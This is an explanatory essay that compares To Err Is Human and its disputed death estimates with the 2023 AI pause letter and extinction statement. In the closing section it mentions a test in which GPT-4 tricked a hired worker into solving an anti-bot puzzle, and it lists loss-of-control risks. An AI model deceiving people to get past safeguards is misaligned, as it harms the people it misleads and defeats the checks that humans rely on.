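# AI safety documents and incidents compared with To Err Is Human, the 1999 report on medical error

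## What did To Err Is Human report, and what followed from it?

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) is a report on the injuries and deaths that medical errors cause in the United States. The Institute, a private nonprofit that advises on health policy under a congressional charter, released it on November 29, 1999, and published it as a book the next year. Its best-known claim is that errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 patients in American hospitals every year. Within three months, President Clinton adopted its main goal and endorsed nearly all of its recommendations. Many people in health care consider the report the start of the modern field of patient safety.

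In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes a known problem up the agenda of the public and of policymakers. John Kingdon popularized the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* (1997) to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Plane crashes and oil spills are typical cases. Kingdon thought that such events seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves and usually need to build on an existing worry. A report or statement that has the same effect can be called a focusing document, and *To Err Is Human* is one of the clearest examples.

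AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, has four candidates for a similar role:

- In the pause letter of March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- In the extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, hundreds of researchers and executives called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.
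- The International AI Safety Report, which a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025, is a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots.
- Publicized AI incidents are widely covered events in which an AI system caused harm, or allegedly did, such as the death in 2018 of a pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona.

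The comparison depends on whether any of the four measured harm credibly enough to change what machine learning students are taught. It therefore matters what the medical report contained and how much of what followed resulted from it.

### Contents and recommendations

William Richardson, the head of the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, chaired the 19-person committee that wrote the report. Most members were doctors, professors or heads of hospitals and health plans, but the Institute also chose the health director of Delta Air Lines, a manager from General Electric and the director of a consumer group.

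The death figures were extrapolated from two earlier studies of hospital records, and critics soon disputed them. The committee compared them with other causes of death in the country. Even the lower estimate, 44,000 deaths a year, was higher than the toll from road accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516). But it exceeded road deaths by only about 540, and the upper estimate was more than twice the lower one. The committee also estimated that preventable injuries cost $17 billion to $29 billion a year, counting lost income and disability as well as care.

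To Err Is Human defined an error as either carrying out a sound plan wrongly or following a plan that was wrong to begin with. It defined an adverse event as an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying condition. The two overlap only in part. In one of the committee's examples, a patient has surgery and then dies of pneumonia caught in the hospital. The death is an adverse event whether or not there was an error, but it counts as preventable if an inquiry traces the pneumonia to an error such as poor hand washing by staff.

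The committee mainly argued that most errors came from the way hospitals organized their work, and that careless individuals accounted for few of them. The National Academies' *Preventing Death and Injury From Medical Errors Requires Dramatic, System-Wide Changes* (1999), the press release for the report, gave examples. Hospitals stocked wards with full-strength drugs that were toxic unless diluted. Illegible notes led staff to give patients drugs to which they had a known allergy. When a patient had several doctors, often none of them knew all the patient's medicines. The committee still held individuals responsible for their actions, but it thought that blame did little to prevent the same error from happening again. If a hospital punishes a nurse for picking up the wrong vial but leaves the vial on the shelf, another nurse can make the same mistake.

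Much of this came from cognitive psychology and human factors engineering, the study of how equipment and working conditions lead people to make mistakes. The committee took aviation as its model. US commercial airlines had no deaths in 1998, and the committee judged health care to be a decade or more behind other high-risk industries. It called for a 50% reduction in errors within five years and said it would be "irresponsible" to expect less.

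The recommendations named the bodies that were to act:

- Congress was to create a Center for Patient Safety inside the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with $30 million to $35 million a year at first and at least $100 million later. It was also to protect internal safety data from use in lawsuits.
- State governments were to collect mandatory reports of events that led to death or serious harm, with separate, confidential, voluntary systems for lesser errors.
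- Regulators and accreditors were to require hospitals and other health care organizations to run safety programs under a named executive.
- Public and private purchasers of health care were to give those organizations financial reasons to improve.
- Licensing bodies were to re-examine doctors and nurses periodically, in part on their knowledge of safety practices.
- Professional societies were to set up permanent safety committees, write a curriculum on patient safety and press for its adoption in training and certification.
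- The Food and Drug Administration was to set standards for drug packaging and make companies test new drug names for confusion with existing ones.
- Health care organizations themselves were to adopt non-punitive error reporting, team training and proven medication practices.

To Err Is Human addressed none of its recommendations to medical schools. The committee tried to influence teaching through the professional societies and examiners whose requirements schools and hospitals have to meet.

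### How the report reached the public

Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician who sat on the committee, had already set out both the numbers and the argument about systems in *Error in Medicine*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 1994. The journal's editor, George Lundberg, placed it in the issue before Christmas, hoping reporters would miss it. A public radio journalist in Boston noticed it anyway, and Lundberg then got hate mail from doctors, according to *Pushing the profession* (Millenson, 2002), a history of the subject by a former health reporter.

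The death of Betsy Lehman, a 39-year-old health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, did more to influence the medical profession. She died at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute on December 3, 1994, near the end of treatment for breast cancer. The cause appeared to be a known risk of aggressive chemotherapy. More than two months later, clerks reviewing records found that staff had misread an ambiguous protocol and given her the full four-day dose on each of the four days. The *Globe* published the story on its front page on March 23, 1995. Because Dana-Farber was one of the most respected cancer hospitals in the country, it was hard to blame the error on a bad doctor at a bad hospital. Dana-Farber accepted full responsibility, and the *Globe* went on to investigate how such mistakes happen in general.

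Other cases came to light in the same months, including those of a surgeon in Michigan who removed the wrong breast and a diabetic patient in Tampa who lost the wrong foot. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, replied in letters to some 200 newspapers that doctors and patients met more than nine million times a day and that egregious mistakes were isolated. Millenson objected to using all these encounters as the denominator, because they include every sore throat and make almost any number of surgical disasters look small. By October 1996 the AMA had changed course and announced a National Patient Safety Foundation.

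When the Institute's committee began work in 1998, its data were old, the public had heard of Lehman, and earlier reports on the quality of care had led to little. *When the IOM Speaks* (Leape, 2021) describes how the committee set out to learn why those reports had failed. It held a workshop for print and broadcast journalists, who advised it to keep things simple and to offer a victim and a villain. Safety suited this advice better than quality did, because the victims were ordinary patients and the villain could be a defective system, which doctors might accept more readily than an attack on themselves. According to Millenson's *December 1994*, which draws on a 2015 symposium with people behind the report, the journalists also said to avoid the word "quality" and to speak of "medical error". The Institute also hired a public relations firm.

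Accounts of the funding differ. At the symposium Kenneth Shine, the Institute's former president, recalled that no outside funder would pay for a report on medical error, for fear of undermining patients' trust. The Institute set aside money from its own endowment for three years and then got matching funds from the National Academy of Sciences. But Leape writes that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave $2 million to establish the committee, and the National Academies credited the National Research Council and the Commonwealth Fund. These sources may have paid for different parts of a project that produced two reports. In any case, the Institute used some of its own money, which was unusual for it.

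*To Err Is Human* opens with the names of Lehman, of a man who had the wrong leg amputated, and of an eight-year-old boy who died in minor surgery after a drug mix-up, and then gives the statistics. Newspapers had continued to cover medical errors. In 1999 the *Globe* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* each ran a four-part series on them, and more than 20 other papers reprinted the *Inquirer*'s. Television producers and congressional staff later used these stories to find patients who could speak about their cases.

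The Institute planned to release the report on Wednesday, December 1. On Monday, a slow news day, a television network broke the embargo and the others followed. The Institute brought Leape and another committee member, Donald Berwick, to Washington for interviews that evening. Most of the coverage led with 98,000, the top of the range. Leape thought the reporting was reasonably faithful, but that the number overshadowed the explanation about systems.

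### The political response

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *The Kaiser/Harvard Health News Index* (1999) gives the best measure of how widely news of the report spread. Pollsters interviewed 1,515 adults between December 3 and 13, and 51% said they had closely followed the report, which had been professionally publicized. That was more than for any other health policy story that year, though 73% had closely followed the crash of EgyptAir flight 990 that autumn. Only 42% could say that the report described errors as a big problem, and 43% did not know enough to answer. About a third wrongly thought it called for tougher malpractice laws. Later writers often overstate public knowledge of the report by quoting the 51% as the share of Americans who knew its conclusions.

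On December 7, Clinton gave a federal task force 60 days to work out how to carry out the recommendations, and told the more than 300 private health plans that covered federal employees to start safety programs. The day before, he had signed a law providing $25 million for research on quality and errors. When a reporter asked whether the White House should have acted sooner, Clinton (1999) answered in *Remarks on Improving Health Care Quality and Ensuring Patient Safety* that work had been going on for three years, but that the report's "actual calculation of the numbers of lives lost" had focused everybody's attention, including his own.

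Senators held a hearing on December 13, two weeks after the report's release (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 106-847*, 1999). According to California Healthline's *MEDICAL ERRORS*, Nancy Dickey, a former president of the AMA, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal mandate to report errors was not needed and would not improve care.

On February 22, 2000, the President endorsed nearly every recommendation and adopted the goal of halving preventable errors in five years. The White House's *Clinton-Gore Administration Announces New Actions to Improve Patient Safety* (2000) lists the measures, including budget requests of $20 million for error research and the new center and $33 million for reporting systems at the Food and Drug Administration. It also lists a planned rule requiring the more than 6,000 hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to run error-reduction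 programs. Congress later appropriated $50 million a year for patient safety research. Eight state legislatures passed laws on medical errors within a year of the report. In July 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients when an error had harmed them.

Nobody could tell whether medical errors fell by half, because the United States had no national system for counting them. Ten years after the report, Leape and his co-authors called progress "frustratingly slow".

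### How much of this was the report's doing?

Stelfox and colleagues (2006) studied patient safety publications and federal research awards in the five years before and after the report's release. In MEDLINE, the main database of medical journals, articles on patient safety rose from 59 to 164 per 100,000. Their rate had already been rising by 3% a quarter, but after allowing for this the researchers still found an immediate jump of 64%. The jump initially consisted of commentary, while the rate of original research fell by 21% and then grew faster than before. Organizational culture replaced malpractice as the most common topic.

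Federal awards rose from 5 to 141 per 100,000. This was a bigger change, but awards had also been growing faster beforehand, at 62% a year from a very small base. They departed from that trend only in the 2001 fiscal year, when they rose by 569% over it. This fits the view that the report influenced research largely through the money Congress voted. Stelfox and colleagues were cautious about saying that the report caused these changes. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effects from those of other events in the same years.

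Other efforts also pushed hospitals toward safer care, and most began before the report. Anesthesiologists had formed a safety committee in the 1980s, after a television exposé and a rise in malpractice premiums, and anesthesia deaths had fallen by about 90% within a decade. About 20 states already required error reporting. The AMA's patient safety foundation was nearly three years old, and the Joint Commission had strengthened its system for reporting serious events. In November 2000 the Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large employers, began to push hospitals toward computerized drug ordering, which catches many prescribing mistakes. These employers had read the report, but they also paid for much of the country's health care and so had their own reasons to want fewer injuries.

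According to Millenson, two other reports from the Institute failed with the press. One, published early in 1999, concluded that many cancer patients did not get treatments known to work. The other, *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), came from the committee that wrote *To Err Is Human*. Millenson blames the second report's failure on its lack of human stories and its long lists of possible actions. So the Institute's prestige was not enough to get a report noticed. *To Err Is Human* also had a death toll, named victims and five years of newspaper stories behind it, and it is hard to say which of these it could have done without. Leape, who has more reason than most to favor the research, credits the report with bringing to the public what he and his colleagues had been unable to.

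### The route into medical teaching

Teaching changed more slowly than research or politics, and it changed first where an accreditor could require it. Wong (2014), in *How Health Professions Education Can Advance Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, reports that in 2002 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education began to require formal training in six areas of competence. Two of them bear on safety. Under "systems-based practice", for example, residents were to learn to take part in identifying system errors and putting solutions in place. The hospital programs where new American doctors train as residents need the council's approval, and computing has no close equivalent to this requirement. Wong writes of a trend that coincided with *To Err Is Human* and *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, which is a weaker claim than saying the two reports caused it.

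Model curricula followed To Err Is Human. The Institute published a report on the education of health professionals in 2003, and a nursing project funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation turned the competencies in that report into teaching goals. Canadian bodies produced a safety framework for all the health professions in 2008. The World Health Organization issued a curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009 and extended it to other professions in 2011.

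Medical schools lagged behind in teaching patient safety. *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009) surveyed the directors of internal medicine courses in 2006, seven years after *To Err Is Human*, and only 25% of those who replied said their school had an explicit safety curriculum. *A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education* (Jain, Aiyer and colleagues, 2020) found that the share had risen to 45.6% in a follow-up survey in 2012, thirteen years after *To Err Is Human*.

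American Medical News (2010) reported that two-thirds of 126 medical schools had told their accreditor in 2007–08 that at least one required course included patient safety, though a lecture or two would presumably have been enough to count. The Lucian Leape Institute's *Unmet Needs* (2010), written by a panel of medical educators and safety experts, concluded that schools were doing an inadequate job of teaching systems thinking, human factors and teamwork. It also found that students who suffered demeaning treatment from senior doctors often went on to copy it. Wong similarly argues that a respected colleague can undo a hospital's teaching on error reporting by remarking to students on the wards that nobody ever reads the reports.

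Jain and colleagues also asked course directors about barriers to teaching the subject. Of those who answered, 78% named a lack of faculty time, 65% named a lack of faculty trained to teach it, and 38% said their dean's office had never required it.

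## How was the count of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths made, and how well did it stand up?

*To Err Is Human* based its estimate on two existing studies in which doctors had read samples of hospital records. It extended their results to the more than 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997. The New York study gave 98,000 deaths, and the study of Colorado and Utah gave 44,000. These are separate estimates from different states and different years, not the ends of a margin of error around a best estimate.

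The New York research was the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered patients who left 51 hospitals in 1984. *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Leape, Brennan and Laird, 1991) reports that reviewers examined 30,195 randomly selected records and found 1,133 patients injured by medical treatment. The researchers were interested in injuries that could lead to malpractice claims, so they counted only those that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) used similar methods on 1992 records from Colorado and Utah. Its sample was about half the size, with 14,732 discharges from 28 hospitals and 459 adverse events.

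### The calculation

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

deaths = admissions × share with an adverse event × share of those that were fatal × share judged preventable

The inputs below come from the Institute of Medicine's chapter on the evidence. (The summary at the head of that chapter gives the two adverse event rates in the wrong order.)

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
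| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Result for 33.6 million admissions | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Figure in *To Err Is Human* | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Applying the New York rate of 3.7% to 33.6 million admissions gives about 1,243,000 adverse events. If 13.6% of these were fatal, there were 169,000 deaths, and 58% of those is 98,000.

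The inputs for Colorado and Utah do not produce the lower figure of 44,000. They give 974,000 adverse events, 64,000 deaths and 34,000 preventable deaths, which is 10,000 short. A companion paper on costs counted 265 of the 459 adverse events as preventable, or 58%, but this raises the result only to 37,000. To get 44,000, about 68% of the fatal events would have to be preventable. The main Colorado and Utah paper had not yet appeared, so the committee may have had a separate figure for fatal events, but its chapter gives none. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), a review of the studies the committee cited, also lists the method behind the 44,000 as unknown.

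The missing 10,000 deaths matter because 34,000 is lower than the death toll from either road accidents or breast cancer. With a lower estimate of 34,000, the committee could not have made its most quotable comparison, that even its lower estimate exceeded both tolls.

New York's results gave a higher estimate mostly because the share of adverse events that were fatal was twice as high there as in Colorado and Utah. The committee suggested that the difference arose because health care had changed between 1984 and 1992 and the states had different patients and health systems. Chance may also have played a part. The published percentages imply only about 30 fatal adverse events in the Colorado and Utah sample, so each one represented roughly 2,000 deaths nationwide.

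The formula also assumes that fatal adverse events are as preventable as the rest. Leape, Lawthers and Brennan reviewed the New York cases again in *Preventing medical injury* (1993) and judged 78% of the fatal ones preventable. Using that share would raise the upper estimate to about 132,000.

### How reviewers judged cause and preventability

In New York, nurses and records analysts first checked each record for 18 signs that something might have gone wrong, such as death, cardiac arrest, an unplanned return to the operating room, an unusually long stay or letters hinting at a lawsuit. Two doctors then independently read every record with at least one sign, according to The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, which is otherwise hostile to the study. The doctors judged whether medical care had caused an injury and whether there had been an error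 in the patient's management. The committee counted the 58% of injuries that involved such an error as preventable. The doctors had training and a structured form, and further review settled their disagreements, but they relied on professional opinion, with no fixed criteria for what counted as a cause or an error.

These doctors were looking for injuries and counted deaths only incidentally. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) point out in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that such studies had no method for deciding whether an adverse event had contributed to a later death. In their example, an intensive care patient with failing organs gets a rash from an antibiotic to which he has a known allergy. The rash is a preventable adverse event. If he dies of organ failure a week after doctors change the drug, the error probably did not kill him, but a reviewer could still record an adverse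 event and a death.

*How many deaths are due to medical error?* similarly concludes that the two studies support the adverse event rates of 2.9% and 3.7%. It finds weaker support for calling about half of those events preventable, because neither study defined a preventable adverse event or tested how consistently doctors could recognize one. The number of preventable deaths has the least support.

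### Would the patients have died anyway?

In July 2000 Clement McDonald and two colleagues at Indiana University argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the death figures were highly exaggerated. California Healthline's *Indiana Scientists Question IOM Report* summarizes their objection that the Institute had wrongly assumed that patients who died after an adverse event had died because of it. This is a real problem, because the patients most likely to suffer a complication are often those most likely to die anyway. In one analysis that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, patients who caught the bowel infection *Clostridium difficile* in the hospital already had an 8.0% risk of death, against 1.8% for other patients.

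McDonald and his colleagues tried to work out how many more patients died than would be expected among people that sick. As a baseline, they used the death rate of all the New York patients whose records had gone to the doctors for full review, which they called the high-severity group.

Leape had worked on the New York study and sat on the Institute's committee, so he was defending his own numbers when he replied in the same issue. In *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (2000), he argued that the baseline was wrong because the 18 signs were possible results of an adverse event and did not measure how ill a patient had been beforehand. Someone who recovered smoothly from a major operation or a heart attack showed none of the signs and stayed out of the group. Death was one of the signs, so everyone who died was in the group. If the researchers had used death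 as their only sign, the baseline death rate would have been 100%, and no adverse event could have appeared to add to it.

He seems to be right, but his argument does not lead to a better estimate. A proper baseline would require the death rate among patients who showed some sign other than death, which the study did not collect. Leape accepted that nobody could calculate the excess deaths from the New York data. He also accepted that hindsight may have inflated the count, since doctors who know that a patient died are quicker to blame the treatment.

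His positive evidence was his own review of the deaths caused by negligence, which made up 88% of those attributed to error. He judged that in 14% of these cases the patient was severely ill and the error made the difference between survival and death, and that in the other 86% the error was a major factor. One patient, for example, had signs of a blocked intestine that went untreated for more than 24 hours, until the intestine ruptured. These results were unpublished, and another reviewer might have divided the cases differently.

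Leape also argued that the studies had missed many injuries. Staff do not record every error, and some do not know that they have made one. The New York researchers excluded a group of adverse events discovered only after discharge, equal to about 6% of the adverse events that hospitals caused. The Institute's chapter describes a study of 1,047 patients in three units of a teaching hospital, in which 17.7% suffered a serious adverse event. However, that study defined an adverse event as an inappropriate decision, and two of the units were intensive care. The record reviewers plausibly both missed many injuries and blamed errors for too many of the deaths they found, but nobody knows how far these two faults cancel out.

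### How far reviewers disagreed

In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer studied how consistently doctors judge whether a death was preventable. Doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals in 1995 and 1996. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But they often disagreed about the same patient. After adjusting for this disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good condition with optimal care. Newspapers converted the results into 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

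Disagreement among doctors can inflate a count of this kind. Suppose a typical death had a 10% chance of being preventable, and doctors' guesses vary widely around that figure. Some guesses will be above 50% by chance, and each will add a preventable death to the count. Guesses that are too low don't offset these, because a death rated at 10% wouldn't have been counted anyway.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, including Hofer, measured the reliability of reviews of the same 111 deaths in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). A single review had a reliability of 0.23, which means that 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths and the rest was noise. For 191 deaths in England and Wales, the reliability was 0.27. At about this level, 12 doctors would have to review a record independently for their average rating of one death to be dependable,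 whereas the New York study used two doctors. After the team removed the noise, less than 1% of deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

That result depends heavily on counting only the deaths above the 50% line. The American reviewers also gave each death a percentage chance that it could have been prevented, and these averaged 12.4%. Adding up the chances would give about 12 preventable deaths in every 100, even if no single death were more likely than not to be preventable. But the sample had too many patients with possible adverse events to represent all hospital deaths, and doctors are poor at estimating such chances. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against using the ratings to produce a casualty count, a warning that applies as much to the newspapers' 5,000 as to the Institute's 98,000.

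Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, objected that Hayward and Hofer's patients were mostly elderly veterans, that 6% of 111 is only seven people, and that doctors who had resented the Institute's figures since 1999 might have wanted to find fewer errors. He also rejected the three-month criterion, because the purpose of studying an accident is to protect future patients, regardless of how long the injured patient would have lived. He noted that the 6% was close to the 8% of deaths in the New York study, which is a fair point but supports the lower end of the range. American hospitals had between 715,000 and 776,000 deaths a year in the following decade, and 6% of that is 43,000 to 47,000.

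### Later estimates

Researchers get lower numbers when they start from deaths and ask which ones better care would have prevented than when they start from injuries and extrapolate to deaths. Shojania and Dixon-Woods report that in studies that start from deaths, reviewers usually judge 1% to 3% of hospital deaths preventable, and always under 5%. In the largest, trained reviewers judged that 3.6% of deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable, which would mean about 25,000 deaths a year in the United States. In Healthy Debate (2019), Shojania put the share at around 2%, and the studies behind this view correspond to 15,000 to 35,000 deaths.

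*The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) pooled eight studies covering 74,485 patient records. The median rate of adverse events was 9.2%. Of these events, 43.5% were preventable and 7.4% were fatal. With 33.6 million admissions, the Institute's formula gives about 99,500 deaths, almost the same as the New York result. The match is partly luck, since adverse events were two and a half times as common as in New York but only about half as likely to be fatal. The new estimate also shares the original's weakness in establishing what caused the deaths.

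Higher estimates came from studies using trigger tools, which are lists of clues that a patient's record needs a closer look, such as a treatment often given after a drug reaction. This method finds more injuries than the older reviews did. John James, a NASA toxicologist who headed a patients' advocacy group, combined four such studies in 2013. Relias Media reports that he extrapolated from 4,200 records to 210,000 deaths a year, and thought the true number might be 440,000 because trigger tools miss errors of diagnosis and records are incomplete. According to Scientific American's *How Many Die from Medical Mistakes in U.S. Hospitals?*, he counted deaths that preventable harm had contributed to, a looser standard than deaths it had caused.

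*Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) estimated that error caused 251,454 deaths and called it the third leading cause of death in the country. Makary and Daniel averaged four published rates of preventable death (0.71%, 0.62%, 1.13% and 0.38% of admissions) and multiplied the average, 0.71%, by the 35.4 million admissions of 2013. Three of the rates were based on 12, 9 and 14 deaths. The fourth came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. Two of the studies, including HealthGrades's, covered only Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older, but Makary and Daniel applied the rates to all admissions, about a tenth of which are births. Their total would mean that error caused around a third of all hospital deaths, and Shojania and Dixon-Woods, who edited a journal on patient safety, thought it very likely wrong. Shojania and Dixon-Woods's criticisms seem enough to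 reject the figure of 251,454. They weaken the New York estimate less, because it used a larger random sample and doctors who at least tried to judge preventability, though the doubts about cause of death apply to both.

*Are We Safer Today?* (Bates, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) presents more recent evidence on injuries but no new death toll. In a study that applied a trigger tool to electronic records, 23.6% of hospital admissions had at least one adverse event, and 22.7% of the events were preventable. The share of admissions with an adverse event is more than six times New York's, but Bates and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable, because electronic records probably have fewer gaps and the new method detects more. The higher rate therefore does not show that hospitals became more dangerous.

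The later work makes 98,000 look too high as a count of patients who died from errors and would otherwise have survived. A figure in the low tens of thousands is easier to defend, though any exact number is doubtful because the reviews are unreliable.

### Why a disputed figure could persuade

The case for action did not depend on the exact number. A hospital that kept a toxic concentrate on its wards had reason to remove it whatever the national total was. At 25,000 deaths a year, medical error would still have killed more Americans than AIDS did in the committee's comparison, and about four times as many as workplace injuries. Separately, death certificates recorded 7,391 deaths from medication errors in 1993, in and out of hospitals.

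The figures were also hard to dismiss as campaigning, because the New York results had been in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 1991. Leape noted that nobody had seriously challenged them until they became famous. Critics then had the awkward task of arguing that doctors' mistakes killed fewer people than the Institute had said. By the time James published his estimate, the American Hospital Association was standing by the 1999 figures.

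Shojania and Dixon-Woods credit the estimate with making patient safety a public concern, but they also describe how weak numbers can do harm. Doctors who don't believe a statistic may stop listening to the people who quote it. Attention to deaths can draw money away from preventing drug errors and pressure ulcers, which cause much suffering but seldom kill. And if researchers keep changing what they count, nobody can tell whether care is getting safer.

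### Five tests for a measurement of harm

The dispute suggests five questions to ask about any document that claims to measure harm. *To Err Is Human* did well on the first two and less well on the other three.

- **Harm is counted and not predicted.** The injuries in the two studies had already happened to real patients. The national totals were extrapolations, but from past events.
- **The denominator is known.** Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) could relate their sample to 2,671,863 discharges in New York, and the committee knew the number of admissions nationwide. By contrast, the Institute's chapter mentions 805 incidents that Australian family doctors reported in the 1990s. These showed what kinds of errors occurred but gave no rate, because the number of patients at risk was unknown.
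- **Attribution follows a stated procedure.** Screeners applied a published list of signs, and two doctors then judged whether care had caused the injury. This worked better for injuries than for deaths.
- **Preventability is judged.** The reviewers looked for errors in each adverse event, so the committee could separate preventable harm from the unavoidable risks of treatment. Their judgments were unreliable, but without them the New York figure would have been 169,000.
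- **Others can check the estimate.** The committee cited its sources and summarized them in an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's report. Anyone can reproduce the 98,000 from the published inputs, and critics could argue about each one. Nobody can do the same for the 44,000.

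## What did the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 say, and what did they change?

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out ten weeks apart, and neither includes a count of people harmed by AI. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause, while the statement asked only that the risk of extinction be made a priority. Both got wide press coverage and politicians soon quoted them, but the laboratories did not pause.

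### What the letter asked for, and on what evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors overseeing the work, so that any system that followed the rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

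The Institute also wanted longer-term measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real
- auditing and certification of AI systems
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption

None of these measures concerned teaching.

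The Institute presented the harms in the letter as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilization? The Institute did not say how many people each harm would affect, when it might happen or how likely it was, so readers had no specific claims to check.

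The Institute cited twelve works as evidence of "profound risks". Four are books, including *Life 3.0* by its president, the physicist Max Tegmark. Most of the others are papers on how advanced systems might escape control, which jobs language models could affect, and what kinds of ethical and social harm they might do. Unlike the two hospital studies behind *To Err Is Human*, none of the twelve counts injuries.

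Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) mentioned researchers who had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and a news report of a person who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. Nobody was harmed in the first two cases. The third involved one death, and the Institute had no procedure for deciding how far the chatbot had contributed to it. *To Err Is Human* also opens with individual deaths, but it then gives a national estimate.

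One of the twelve works was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The four disowned the letter within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, gives their main objection, that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

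The Institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and similar harms, had supported laws against them, and saw no need to choose between the two sets of problems. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of indifference, but it was still awkward to cite researchers who rejected the letter's conclusion. The Institute of Medicine did not have this problem with the New York hospital study, since Leape worked on both the study and the report.

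### Could a pause have worked?

Mitchell also complained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared many of the signatories' fears, refused to sign because he thought people in China would keep working on AI if people in America stopped, according to Bove (2023) in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the demand was aimed mainly at OpenAI, which had the strongest model, and would give its competitors time to catch up. Many signatories listed affiliations with those competitors.

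The Institute had answers to most of these objections. The computation used to train a model is a fair guide to its power, so a pause could apply to models above some threshold. Only a few companies could train such models, and six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Biologists had also set a precedent by halting some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975.

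The point about computation is sound, though the Institute named no threshold. Its answer about catching up deals with foreign countries, but Spinellis was concerned about a rival American company a few months behind. The Institute also conceded that the measures it wanted would take much longer than six months, but it hoped the call for a pause would help create the political will for them.

### Who signed the letter, and why

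The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio and Russell both signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Institute. According to Communications of the ACM, the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign. By the end of March the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total on the letter's page later reached 31,810. Some early names were false, because the text leaked on social media before the Institute was ready to verify signatures.

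Some people signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with its text. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories for their reasons. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the names at the top to get public attention.

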